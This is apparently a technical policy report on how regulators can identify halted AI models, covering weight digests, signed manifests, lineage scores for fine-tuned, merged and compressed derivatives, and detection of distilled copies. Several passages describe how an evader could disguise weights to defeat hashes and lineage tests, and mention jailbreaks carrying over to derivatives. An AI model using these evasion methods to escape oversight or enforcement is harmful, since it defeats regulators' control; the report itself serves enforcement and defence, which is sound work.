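An inspector with access to a provider's weight files still has to establish that they are the ones named in an order, usually by comparing digests. A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, which accepts a file of any size. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters.

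The same file gives the same digest on every computer, but the slightest change gives an unrelated one. The SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello", which differs by a single bit in the standard text encoding, begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, or to reconstruct a file from its digest. A careful drafter would still list digests from two unrelated hash functions, in case someone finds a flaw in one.

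### From many files to one digest

Developers usually split a large model into many files. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each takes up about 140 GB, which the developer might store in 30 files of just under 5 GB. Anyone who has the files can get one digest for the whole model in three steps:

1. Hash each of the 30 files.
2. List the file names and their digests in a fixed order. This list is the manifest.
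3. Hash the manifest.

Changing one bit in a file changes both that file's digest and the manifest's digest. The drafter can put the manifest's digest in the order and the 30-line manifest in an annex, so that an inspector can check each file separately. If 29 of the 30 files match, the holder almost certainly started from the named model, even though the manifest's digest is different.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025) report in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that hashing 100 GB with SHA-256 on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. They consider this a bottleneck for companies that check dozens of model versions a day, and propose computing the hashes on the chips that run the model. The delay is acceptable for an inspector who has only one model to check.

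### Signing the manifest

A developer can show who made a file by signing the manifest with a private key, which a digest alone does not show. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry format for such signatures. The signature covers the whole manifest, which can include configuration files and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces for the model) as well as the weights.

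According to the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing*, a free software tool, the tool checks a signed model by verifying the signature, hashing the user's files again and comparing the new manifest, or list of hashes, with the signed one. A signer can leave out files that do not affect the model, such as a README. The tool hashes only whole files or sections of files, not the individual tables of numbers inside them, so someone who saves the same 70 billion weights in 15 files instead of 30 gets a different manifest.

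NVIDIA signs each version of its own models in this format. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the format, reports adding it to NVIDIA's model catalogue and, as a prototype, to Google's Kaggle. CoSAI, another industry group, approved its own guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts*, in September 2025.

These tools are designed to protect users from tampered files, and those users want the check to succeed, whereas a person evading a halt order wants it to fail. The holder can delete the signature, which is in a separate file, without affecting the model, but an aircraft owner is not allowed to remove the data plate. Even without the signature, an inspector can still identify an exact copy by recalculating the digests from the weights.

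The format also accepts self-signed certificates, in which only the signer vouches for the signer's identity. An order that relies on signatures should therefore specify the developer's public key.

### Commit identifiers on model hubs

The model hub Hugging Face already calculates SHA-256 digests. Its repositories use Git, a system for tracking versions of files. Git works poorly with very large files, so the repository contains a small "pointer file" in place of each one, as Hugging Face's *Xet* explains. The pointer file gives the real file's SHA-256 digest and size, and a second hash that the site uses for storage, according to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*.

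A drafter could easily copy the wrong identifier from such a page. The page for Hugging Face's *2022 NIST RMF Response* (2022), a policy document stored on the site, shows three for one PDF:

- the commit, db5f5c0 (shortened);
- the SHA-256 digest, beginning 42d00486;
- the storage hash, beginning 576e5cde.

A commit identifies one saved state of the whole repository. Correcting a spelling mistake in the README creates a new commit, even though the weights haven't changed. If another user uploads the same weights elsewhere on the site, the copy has a different commit but the same SHA-256 digest. An order should therefore identify the weights by SHA-256 digest and use the commit only to record where the regulator found them.

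Software can also request a model by branch or tag name. A reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* distinguishes these names from the commit, which never changes. The developer can point a branch name such as "main" to new weights at any time, so using one in an order is as unsafe as using a provider's alias.

### What a match and a mismatch show

If a suspect file's digest matches one listed in an order, the file contains the same bytes as the one the regulator hashed. A match is much stronger evidence than any comparison of answers, but it does not show how the holder uses the weights, or which system prompt and safety classifiers the holder runs with them.

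A mismatch shows only that at least one bit is different. Suppose someone flips the lowest bit of one weight in the 140 GB model, changing the weight from 0.015625 to about 0.015747 in the common format bfloat16. The new digest would be unrelated to the original, but no user would notice a difference in the model's behavior. The files contain about 1.12 trillion bits, so about 1.12 trillion versions differ from the original in a single bit, each with its own digest.

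Much larger changes can be nearly as hard to notice. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, altered 90 tables of weights in a small language model to make its files compress better, either by rounding off the lowest bit of the weights or by setting a small share of them to zero. The altered model's first choice for the next piece of text matched the original's 97.3% of the time, and its accuracy on one language test went from 42.9% to 43.1%. The compressed files were 6.2% smaller. If someone did this just to save storage, they would unintentionally create a model that an order listing only the original digests would not cover.

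Quantisation changes the files more obviously. At 4 bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 35 GB, plus a little for the scaling factors that most methods add, and none of its weight files matches the original manifest. Two people who quantise the model with different settings will generally get files that do not match each other.

### Six files for one network

Two weight files with different digests can even produce exactly the same answers. The units in a hidden layer, which lies between a network's input and its output, have no natural order. A tiny network might have one input and three hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by its first weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by its second weight. The network then adds the three results.

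| Unit | First weight | Second weight | Result for input 2 | Result for input −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 26 | 8 |

The weight file lists the three first weights and then the three second weights. A programmer can put the units in any of six orders, as long as each unit's two weights move together:

| Order of units | Contents of the file |
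|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2, −1, 3, 5, 4, 1 |
| A, C, B | 2, 3, −1, 5, 1, 4 |
| B, A, C | −1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 |
| B, C, A | −1, 3, 2, 4, 1, 5 |
| C, A, B | 3, 2, −1, 1, 5, 4 |
| C, B, A | 3, −1, 2, 1, 4, 5 |

All six files give the same output for every input, such as 26 for an input of 2 and 8 for an input of −2, because the order of the units does not affect the sum. Each file has a different digest.

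A layer of *d* units has *d*! (*d* factorial) possible orders, or *d* × (*d* − 1) × … × 1. For a network with several hidden layers, *Model Merging* (2026) gives the total as the product of the layers' factorials, *d*₁! × *d*₂! × … × *d*ₗ!. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and two layers of ten have about 13 trillion combinations. The number of orders for a layer of 1,000 units has 2,568 digits.

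Rescaling produces more equivalent files. If a programmer doubles unit A's first weight to 4 and halves its second to 2.5, the unit still outputs 20 for an input of 2. In a real model, changing the order in which a computer adds numbers can cause tiny rounding differences. But Koike-Akino used reordering, rescaling and similar changes to produce different files for a working language model, and measured no difference in the sampled outputs.

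### Recognising altered weights

One remedy is to convert every model to a standard form before hashing it. In the example, this could mean sorting the units by their first weight. All six files would then become −1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and have the same digest.

A standard form for a real network also has to undo rescaling. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes a method that divides each unit's incoming weights by their overall size and multiplies its outgoing weights by the same amount. Unit A then has the weights 1 and 10, whether it started with 2 and 5 or with 4 and 2.5. The method removes rescaling exactly, but it undoes reordering only approximately, by matching the units to those of a reference network. That may be good enough for measuring the distance between two networks, but not for hashing, because any small remaining difference gives an unrelated digest.

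Today's language models also allow changes that no sorting rule can undo. In the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, a programmer can transform one table of weights and reverse the effect in the next. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such changes, shows that the possible transformations form a continuous range. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses rotations of this kind to prepare models for quantisation, so engineers have ordinary reasons to make them. Zhao and colleagues also show that some common networks have equivalent forms that reordering and rescaling do not explain.

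Even a perfect standard form would not help much in enforcing a halt order. It would catch someone who only reordered or rescaled the weights, but anyone able to do that could also change one bit and get a different hash.

The regulator could also list the digests of every version it knows about, including popular quantised copies. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) points out that any change to the weights changes their cryptographic hash, so the list can never be complete. But it produces practically no false matches, and an honest holder can check a file against it in minutes. A model hub that already stores SHA-256 digests could search for listed files without opening any of them, and block new uploads of the same files. The list would work best against the many people who download a model and never alter it. The regulator would have to keep adding to it, as the FAA has had to add omitted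 part numbers for aircraft seats.

A third approach uses a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the weights change slightly. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (Yang and Chen, 2025) describes one for image-recognition networks. The method keeps the largest weights, divides them into segments and measures the shape of the distribution of values in each segment. It combines these measurements with a description of the network's structure and converts them into a string of bits. If the strings of two models differ by less than a chosen threshold, the method reports one as a copy of the other.

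The threshold makes false matches possible. Yang and Chen describe an earlier method that detected more than 98% of copies but also wrongly matched 3% of unrelated models. At that rate, a search of 100,000 unrelated models would wrongly match 3,000 of them. Yang and Chen tested their own method on image networks, which are much smaller than today's language models, so the results only weakly support using it in an order about a large language model.

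The similarity fingerprint also depends on a secret key. If the regulator published the key, holders could test their own models, but evaders could keep altering a copy until it no longer matched. If the regulator kept the key secret, holders could not tell from the order whether it applied to their models. A similarity fingerprint is therefore better for finding suspect models than for defining what an order covers. Investigators could then examine those models with lineage tests, which look for statistical evidence that one set of weights descends from another.

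### Comparison with serial numbers and part numbers

Unlike a serial number, a digest does not identify an individual copy. If a company has the same weights on 500 servers, all 500 copies have the same digest. An order to seal a particular copy would have to identify the server or storage device.

| | Serial number | Part number | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | One item | A design that many items share | Exact file contents that many copies share |
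| Where it comes from | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | A calculation anyone with the file can do |
| After a slight alteration | Normally stays the same | Stays the same unless someone assigns a new one | Becomes unrelated to the old one |
| Can it be wrong? | Yes, as with the two helicopter rotor heads | Yes | Only if someone records it wrongly or hashes the wrong file |

A digest is therefore closer to a part number, especially those of the A320's flight computers, which change with the software. But part numbers can also show that two designs are related, which let the directive on Thommen's air data computers cover minor variants with the pattern AC32.10.21.10.XX. Digests allow no such pattern, because even a slight change to a model produces an unrelated digest. A halt order that identifies weights only by digest needs a separate entry for each variant.

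### Lodging digests in advance

A regulator can download and hash the files of an open-weight model, but not those of a hosted one. Suppose it halts a hosted model and orders the provider to seal the weights, and the provider hands over a file. An inspector can hash the file but, with no earlier hash to compare, cannot tell whether the provider has substituted another model. If the provider had lodged the model's hash with the regulator at release, the inspector would detect a substitution.

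A provider can lodge a digest without disclosing the weights. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because it fixes the contents of the file. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that authorities such as those under the EU's AI Act could verify proofs based on commitments. If the weights were stolen, the regulator could also use the digest to confirm that a file circulating online was an exact copy of them.

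The digest shows that the provider had a particular file, but not that it used this file to answer customers or gave it to safety testers. Testers should therefore record the digest of the weights they test. That would be a change from current commercial practice. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed evaluation services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI and found that none cryptographically signed its results.

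Linking a digest to the answers customers receive is harder. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose that the provider publish a commitment to its model in advance. An auditor then sends requests that look like any customer's and afterwards requires the provider to prove how it computed the answers. The proof allows for ordinary rounding differences. In their example, if the provider cheats on a tenth of requests and the test catches only 1% of the dishonest answers, auditing about 3,000 requests still gives a 95% chance of catching the provider.

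Guo and colleagues assume that the provider is cheating to save money, for example by substituting a cheaper model, and that it cannot recognise the auditor. A provider that defied a halt order might have other motives and be willing to spend more on concealment. Commercial services also cannot yet certify individual answers. Ansari classes a certificate covering the input, the model and the output as needing roughly five to ten years of research.

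The European Commission comes close to requiring hashes in its *Model Documentation Form*, part of a code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models. The form requests evidence of a model's authenticity "where available", such as a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, or a web address if it offers the model as a service. It therefore suggests a hash for models that the regulator could often download and hash itself, but only an address for models whose files the regulator cannot see.

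The EU's AI Office also receives this information only on request, which may come after a dispute has begun. Signatories do not have to complete the form for free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

A registry would be a natural place for the digests. *AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends a public, searchable database that gives each registered model a unique identifier, and recommends requiring users to check that their models are registered. If the registry also listed each model's digest, users could check the file itself and not just the model's name.

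A useful rule would require a provider to file the manifest for each set of weights, including quantised versions, before serving it, and to file a new one whenever the weights changed. The provider would also have to list every model identifier that uses those weights. Spoczynski and Melara point out that each fine-tuned or quantised version needs hashing and signing again, so a busy provider might make many entries, but software could automate most of them.

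With such a record, the Commerce Department could have applied its June 2026 order to one set of weights "under any name". If Anthropic served Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from identical files, one manifest would have covered both but not Claude Mythos Preview. The manifest would probably also have covered the July release of Fable 5 with its new classifier.

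## Tracing fine-tuned, merged and compressed derivatives

Fine-tuning, merging or quantising a halted model produces weights with a new digest. To find these derivatives, an investigator can read what their developers have declared or compare their weights with the halted model's.

### What developers declare

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, found 2,942,466 public model records on Hugging Face. Uploaders can name a model's parent, or several parents for a merge, in a metadata field called base_model. The field is optional, and nobody verifies it. Hugging Face infers the type of relationship unless the uploader states it.

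Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of the site's models specify a parent. Some of the others have no parent to name because their developers trained them from scratch.

*modelDNA* (Adil and Aamir, 2026) gives a lower figure, stating that over 60% of the site's models document no parent. It cites Horwitz and colleagues, but they use "over 60%" for models with no documentation at all. Their figure is itself doubtful, since *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models had a model card, the developer's page describing the model.

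Developers who do name a model's origin may name an earlier ancestor instead of the immediate parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) covered more than 800,000 models, of which about 330,000 had cards with useful information about their origin. A manual check of 500 cards suggested that fewer than half of those 330,000 named the immediate parent. Many named only the original pretrained model. If a regulator halted a fine-tuned version of Llama and someone fine-tuned it again, the new model's card might mention only Llama, and a search for the halted model's name would miss the new model.

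Some developers hide where a model came from. Adil and Aamir recall the Llama3-V project of June 2024, which turned out to be substantially copied from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. A halt order would give developers a stronger reason to hide a model's origin. Declared parentage is still an easy way to find the developers most likely to comply, and a regulator could notify them on the first day.

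### Why similar weights can mislead

The main difficulty for a lineage test is that unrelated models also resemble each other, because developers build and train them in much the same way.

In July 2025, a dispute arose over whether Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. An anonymous group compared the two by measuring how the spread of values in certain weight tables changes from layer to layer. The resulting curves had a correlation of 0.927, while the group put unrelated pairs of models at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the claim.

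*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later applied the group's published method to 27 pairs of models from different developers with no shared base. Five pairs had correlations of 0.927 or higher, including Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B at 0.956. A correlation of 0.927 is therefore weak evidence of copying on its own, and an order that used it as a threshold would have wrongly covered several unrelated models.

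### A lineage score, step by step

The method in *Training Leaves Traces*, called centred residual signatures, removes the structure that all such networks share and compares what is left. A language model passes data through a stack of layers, each of which calculates a correction and adds it to the data. In one part of each layer, a table of weights transforms the data and a second table transforms the result back into the original format. The test uses these two tables:

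1. Multiply the two tables to get a single square table, *M*.
2. Calculate the average of the numbers on the diagonal of *M*, from top left to bottom right, and subtract it from each of them. Training makes the diagonal stand out in almost every network of this kind, so this step removes the shared pattern. Call the result *R*.
3. Compare the *R* of the halted model with the *R* of the suspect model. Multiply the numbers in corresponding positions, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the two tables. The size of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.
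4. Match each layer of one model with the most similar layer of the other, and average the results over all *n* layers.

As a formula, the score for models A and B is:

*S*(A, B) = (1/*n*) × Σ (*R*ᴬ · *R*ᴮ) / (‖*R*ᴬ‖ × ‖*R*ᴮ‖)

The dot stands for the multiplying and adding in step 3, the double bars for size, and Σ for the sum over matched layers. Identical models score 1, and unrelated models score about 0.

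Suppose that each model has only one layer and that *M* has two rows and two columns:

| Model | *M* (first row; second row) | Average of diagonal | *R* (first row; second row) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted model | −5, 2; 1, −3 | −4 | −1, 2; 1, 1 |
| Fine-tuned version | −5, 2; 2, −3 | −4 | −1, 2; 2, 1 |
| Unrelated model | −4, 1; 0, −6 | −5 | 1, 1; 0, −1 |

For the halted model and the fine-tuned version, the products add up to 1 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 8. The sizes are √7 and √10, so the score is 8/√70, or 0.96. For the halted model and the unrelated one, the products add up to −1 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the score is 0. Without step 2, the unrelated model would have scored 0.88 simply because both tables have large negative numbers on the diagonal.

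Multiplying the tables also gives the same result after the reordering and rescaling that change a digest. In the three-unit network whose weights can be stored as any of six different files, the product is (2 × 5) + (−1 × 4) + (3 × 1) = 9 for every file. It is still 9 after a programmer doubles one of a unit's weights and halves the other.

The investigator still needs a threshold. The method scores the halted model against models known to be unrelated to it and takes the highest of those scores. A suspect that scores higher counts as related. For Llama 2 7B, *Training Leaves Traces* used seven independently trained models with the same architecture, and the highest score was 0.0004. Three known descendants scored far more:

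- Vicuna, a fine-tuned version: 0.996
- Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own fine-tuned version: 0.995
- CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on program code: 0.336

### What zero errors can prove

The test made no false matches among the seven unrelated models, but seven is a small sample. If a test's false-match rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no false matches in *n* independent comparisons is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean result cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

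*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For seven comparisons, *p* is 34.8%, meaning that a test that wrongly matched about a third of unrelated models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all seven without an error. The wide gap between 0.0004 and 0.336 suggests that the true false-match rate is much lower, but a court that asked for a measured rate would have only the seven comparisons as evidence.

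Other studies have larger samples. *Training Leaves Traces* also tested its method on small language models of about 30 million weights. The investigators had trained all of these models themselves, so they knew each one's ancestry. The lowest score among the 21 related pairs was 0.855, and the highest among the 24 unrelated pairs was 0.004.

The modelDNA tool is designed for quick checks of models on Hugging Face. It takes about two minutes to read 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. It always samples the same positions in a given weight table, so it can compare the samples number by number. It combines four kinds of similarity into a probability, and reports a match at 0.90 or above and an unresolved result between 0.50 and 0.90.

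Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent model, and did not rely on the metadata field. The tool ranked the right parent first every time. In 107 comparisons between unrelated models, the highest probability was 0.66, so there were no false matches.

Chen and colleagues propose a spectral fingerprint. To compare two models, they reduce a weight table in each layer to one number, its overall size, and then correlate the two sequences of sizes. Their reported sample of over 110 pairs counts each of 57 original pairs twice, the second time with slight random noise added to the weights. The original pairs included 27 of independent models, 10 of different-sized models from the same series (such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B), and 20 of models that shared a base model. Every pair with a shared base scored at least 0.997, and no other pair scored above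 0.930.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest sample, using an earlier test by Nikolic and others that compares only the models' outputs. The test falsely matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs and missed 14 of 160 related ones.

| Test | Unrelated pairs | False matches | Highest false-match rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred signatures, Llama 2 | 7 | 0 | 34.8% |
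| Centred signatures, small models | 24 | 0 | 11.7% |
| Spectral fingerprint, shared base or not | 37 | 0 | 7.8% |
| modelDNA | 107 | 0 | 2.8% |
| Output comparison, run by Li and colleagues | 2,400 | 1 | 0.2% |

Even these limits are too optimistic, because the formula assumes independent comparisons and all the larger samples reuse the same models. The 107 modelDNA pairs, for instance, involve only eight candidate parents. In addition, a reader would choose the threshold for the spectral fingerprint after seeing the scores.

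Even the output comparison, with one false match in 2,400, would wrongly match about 1,200 models in a search of 2.9 million unrelated ones. Researchers would need 2,995 independent comparisons without an error to show that a test's false-match rate is below 0.1%. Until someone does this, a lineage test is good enough to produce a list of suspected derivatives, but not to justify halting every model on the list automatically.

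### Which model came first

A high lineage score does not show which of two models is the ancestor. Suppose a regulator halts a fine-tuned version of Llama because its developer trained it to write malicious software. The original Llama and every harmless fine-tune of it would also match the halted model because they all share an ancestor, so an order that covered every model with a high score would shut them all down.

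Li and colleagues determine which of two related models came first by using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Separate rounds of fine-tuning usually move the parent's weights in unrelated directions, so two children lie in different directions from the parent. From one child, however, the parent and the other child lie in roughly the same direction, because the route to the other child leads back towards the parent.

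With only two weights per model, the parent might be at (0, 0) and its children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. From the child at (1, 0), the directions to the parent and the other child are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), so their similarity is 0.71. The test picks the model with the lower similarity as the parent.

Li and colleagues tried this on 176 language models in 16 families. With one witness, the test ordered parent and child correctly in 95.3% of cases, and averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. They checked the results against developers' declarations on Hugging Face, some of which may be wrong.

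The test was less reliable at telling a parent and child from two siblings, with an accuracy of 82%. This is the distinction that matters most in the malicious-software example, because a sibling of the halted model never contained the weights that its developer trained to be dangerous. A regulator could reasonably use the test to rule out the original Llama, but would need other evidence, such as release dates or training records, before treating a possible sibling as a derivative.

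*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover a whole family tree from the probabilities that each model assigns to given pieces of text, without seeing any weights. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's training examples, and a model's descendants tend to inherit the increase. If one model is better than the original at mathematics problems, and another is better at both mathematics problems and translation, the second probably descends from the first.

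One study tested methods for identifying a model's parent on 25 small trees of seven or nine models each. The main method found the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples, and 56% of the time with only similar examples. Random guessing would be right about one time in six in a seven-model tree. The method also assumes that the investigator knows the original model and all the fine-tuning tasks, and has every model in the tree. Someone enforcing a halt order would rarely have all of this, so the method's results would be leads at best.

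### What access each test needs

| Test | What it can show | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Centred signatures | Two models share an ancestor | Weights of both models, which must have the same number and width of layers, and unrelated models of the same shape |
| modelDNA | The likeliest parent in a reference collection | A small part of the suspect's weight files |
| Spectral fingerprint | Two models share a base | Weights of both models, which may differ in size |
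| Witness Overlap | Which of two relatives came first | Weights of both models and of a third relative |
| Output comparison | Two models are related | Outputs of both models and of unrelated ones |
| Path inference | A family tree | Probabilities for chosen texts from every model, and preferably the training examples |

For open-weight models, an investigator can get everything in the first four rows by downloading files. For a hosted model, the provider would have to run the test under supervision or let an inspector run it. The regulator would also need the halted model's weights for comparison, which is another reason to order the provider to keep a sealed copy. Path inference doesn't require weights, but it does require probabilities that providers such as OpenAI now hide for some models.

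### Merges with a small share of the halted model

A merge can contain any proportion of the halted model, so an investigator may need to estimate the share as well as detect it. Adil and Aamir do this by comparing how far the merge and its possible parents have moved from their common base. For example, take three weights from each of four models:

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
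| Common base | 1.000 | 2.000 | 3.000 |
| Halted model | 1.100 | 2.000 | 2.900 |
| Other parent | 1.000 | 2.200 | 3.000 |
| Merge | 1.025 | 2.150 | 2.975 |

The halted model's first weight is 0.100 above the base, and the merged model's is 0.025 above it, a quarter as much. The other parent's second weight is 0.200 above the base, and the merged model's is 0.150 above it, three-quarters as much. So the merged model is 25% halted model and 75% other parent. In practice, the tool finds the shares that best fit about half a million sampled weights of each type.

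The estimates were close to the recipes that developers had published. The developer of Monarch-7B combined three models with weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still labelled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were almost indistinguishable.

The investigator has to supply a list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading shares. In one trial, Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent, and the tool assigned a 44% share to a grandparent. A regulator that checked only for the halted model could make the same mistake.

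A parent model's overall share of a merge also doesn't show which parts came from it. Another merge, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, has overall shares of 64% and 36%, but its developer varied the mixture from layer to layer, so some parts come entirely from one parent. If a dangerous ability depended mainly on certain layers, a merge could take most of those layers from the dangerous parent even if that parent's overall share were small.

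*Training Leaves Traces* reports perfect results for merges, but it treated a merge as related only if at least half of it came from the reference model. A merge with only 25% from that model counted as unrelated, so not matching it was the correct result. The results therefore don't show whether the test can catch small shares. Scores rose with the share, so the method could probably detect smaller ones, but someone would have to set a threshold for them and measure the errors again. The drafter of an order would also have to choose the smallest share the order covers.

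Li and colleagues tested merges of two models from the same family, including some with shares of 25% and 75%. With one witness, their method correctly placed the merge after the family's original model in about 96% to 97% of cases. It does not identify which models were merged.

### Compression, heavy training and changed shapes

Lineage tests work well on compressed models, which a digest cannot match to their parent at all. In the small-model experiment in *Training Leaves Traces*, quantised versions at 8 and 6 bits scored 0.999. Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit version of Mistral-7B with its parent and found a similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. At that precision, their tool cannot tell a quantised copy from a lightly fine-tuned one, but this hardly matters if the order covers both.

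Pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero, weakens the evidence more. In simple test networks, the centred-signature score fell as low as 0.58 after the researchers pruned 85% of the weights. The highest score for an unrelated network was 0.20, so the test could still tell pruned copies from unrelated networks.

Heavy further training has a similar effect, as CodeLlama's score of 0.336 shows. That is about 800 times the highest score for an unrelated model in the same comparison, but an investigator who expected every descendant to score above 0.9 would have missed it. A threshold should therefore be based on the scores of unrelated models, not those of typical fine-tunes.

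Derivatives are harder to trace when the model's shape has changed. SOLAR-10.7B is a 48-layer model built by expanding a 32-layer parent. The modelDNA tool reported no match between the two because it cannot yet line up models with different numbers of layers. Adil and Aamir had expected this and left SOLAR out of the 13 scored models, so their perfect result does not cover such cases. A regulator must not treat "no match" as clearance when the tool could not compare the models.

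The spectral fingerprint can compare models of different depths, but it is much less accurate when the models share no base. A randomly chosen pair from the same series would score higher than a randomly chosen independent pair only 85% of the time. Slight noise reduced the score for two sizes of Google's Gemma from 0.617 to 0.029. The score would be poor evidence for extending an order from one model to the rest of its series, the way the FAA extended its directive from the MD-11 to the DC-10.

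### Deliberate disguise

Researchers tested most of these methods on models whose developers had no reason to hide anything. Someone evading a halt order could alter the weights to lower the lineage score. In an experiment on a small network, *Training Leaves Traces* reduced the score to the level of an unrelated network while increasing the network's prediction error by only 1.5%. Pushing the score reliably below that level increased the error by 12%. Nobody knows how much equivalent changes would increase the error of a large language model.

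Adil and Aamir acknowledge that published attacks have defeated fingerprints once thought robust. They recommend combining tests that rely on different features of the weights, so that an evader has to defeat them all. A suspect model that matches on features that are hard to disguise but not on those that are easy to disguise deserves a closer look, because ordinary fine-tuning seldom produces that pattern.

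A match is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one. A regulator could reasonably ask the developer of a matching model to explain the match with training records, which an honest developer is likely to have. But a model that shows no match on any test might still be a disguised derivative or a distilled copy.

### Whether the hazard survives

Descent shows where a model's weights came from, but the regulator is concerned about what the model can do. There is less evidence on how far dangerous abilities and flaws survive fine-tuning than on detecting descent.

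Some weaknesses pass to derivatives. Ogawa and colleagues cite Tan and others (2025), who found that jailbreaks designed for a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned derivatives than jailbreaks designed for unrelated models. A jailbreak for a halted model would therefore be a sensible first test of its derivatives, though not every derivative is necessarily vulnerable.

The path-inference experiments offer some evidence about abilities. Ogawa and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task and then on others, and checked whether the effect of the earlier training remained. The later model still did better than the original in 22 of 24 cases when tested on the exact examples from the earlier training, but in only 11 of 24 when tested on new examples of the same task, which is no better than chance. The models apparently remembered particular examples more reliably than they kept a general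 improvement at the task.

These were brief rounds of fine-tuning on harmless tasks such as summarising text, and the researchers measured probabilities rather than task performance. An ability acquired during months of pretraining is probably much harder to remove by accident. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a derivative has every ability its ancestor had.

Measuring how much the weights have changed is not a good substitute for testing the derivative. Chen and colleagues' second measure compares the main directions in two models' weight tables. As they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on more of a training set, its similarity to the original fell from 0.976 to 0.889. Qwen3-4B and its "Thinking" version scored only 0.184. The measure could help a regulator decide which derivatives to test first, but a large change may have removed a dangerous ability, left it unchanged or increased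 it.

Safeguards outside the weights do not pass to derivatives. If the weights that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share leaked and someone fine-tuned them to write poetry, the resulting model would have none of Fable 5's classifiers and might still be able to attack software. A lineage test would give the regulator good reason to examine that model.

The examination should use the test that revealed the hazard in the original. For a derivative of Mythos 5, that could be the Firefox exploit test. A derivative that scored close to Mythos 5's 88% should stay under the order. One that scored about 9%, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, would have a strong case for exemption if testers had also found that a little further training didn't bring the ability back.

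## Detecting distilled copies

A distilled copy has its own weights, so neither a digest nor a lineage test connects it to its teacher. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its much larger R1 model. A lineage test would correctly link the result to Qwen but not to R1. To find distilled copies of a halted model, an investigator has to look for signs that a model was trained on text the halted model generated.

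### Copying, partial use and accidental exposure

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used such transcripts to train Qwen models. Anthropic calls this the largest distillation campaign it has measured.

Other developers combine a teacher's text with other training data. X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, a small programming model, was trained on the outputs of several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a larger Qwen model. A company may not have to send the teacher any requests. According to Anthropic, data vendors sold SenseTime transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

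Exposure can also be accidental. People post chatbot answers on the web, and developers gather web text to train new models, so a model may pick up some of Claude's habits.

A developer can also use the teacher to judge training data. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, had Claude score and filter its data. The student then benefits from the teacher's judgement but is not necessarily trained on the teacher's text. The tests described below would probably miss this kind of copying because they rely on traces of that text.

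### Comparison with an earlier version of the student

An obvious test is to measure how well the suspect model predicts the teacher's answers. But some answers are easy for any model to predict, for instance because they are plainly written. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this by using an earlier version of the suspect:

1. Choose a set of public questions and collect answers from each candidate teacher.
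2. Measure how badly the suspect predicts each answer. This number, the loss, is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that the teacher actually used.
3. Measure the loss of the earlier version on the same answers.
4. Subtract the suspect's loss from the earlier version's loss. The result is the score, and a high score means that the suspect has become much better at predicting that teacher.
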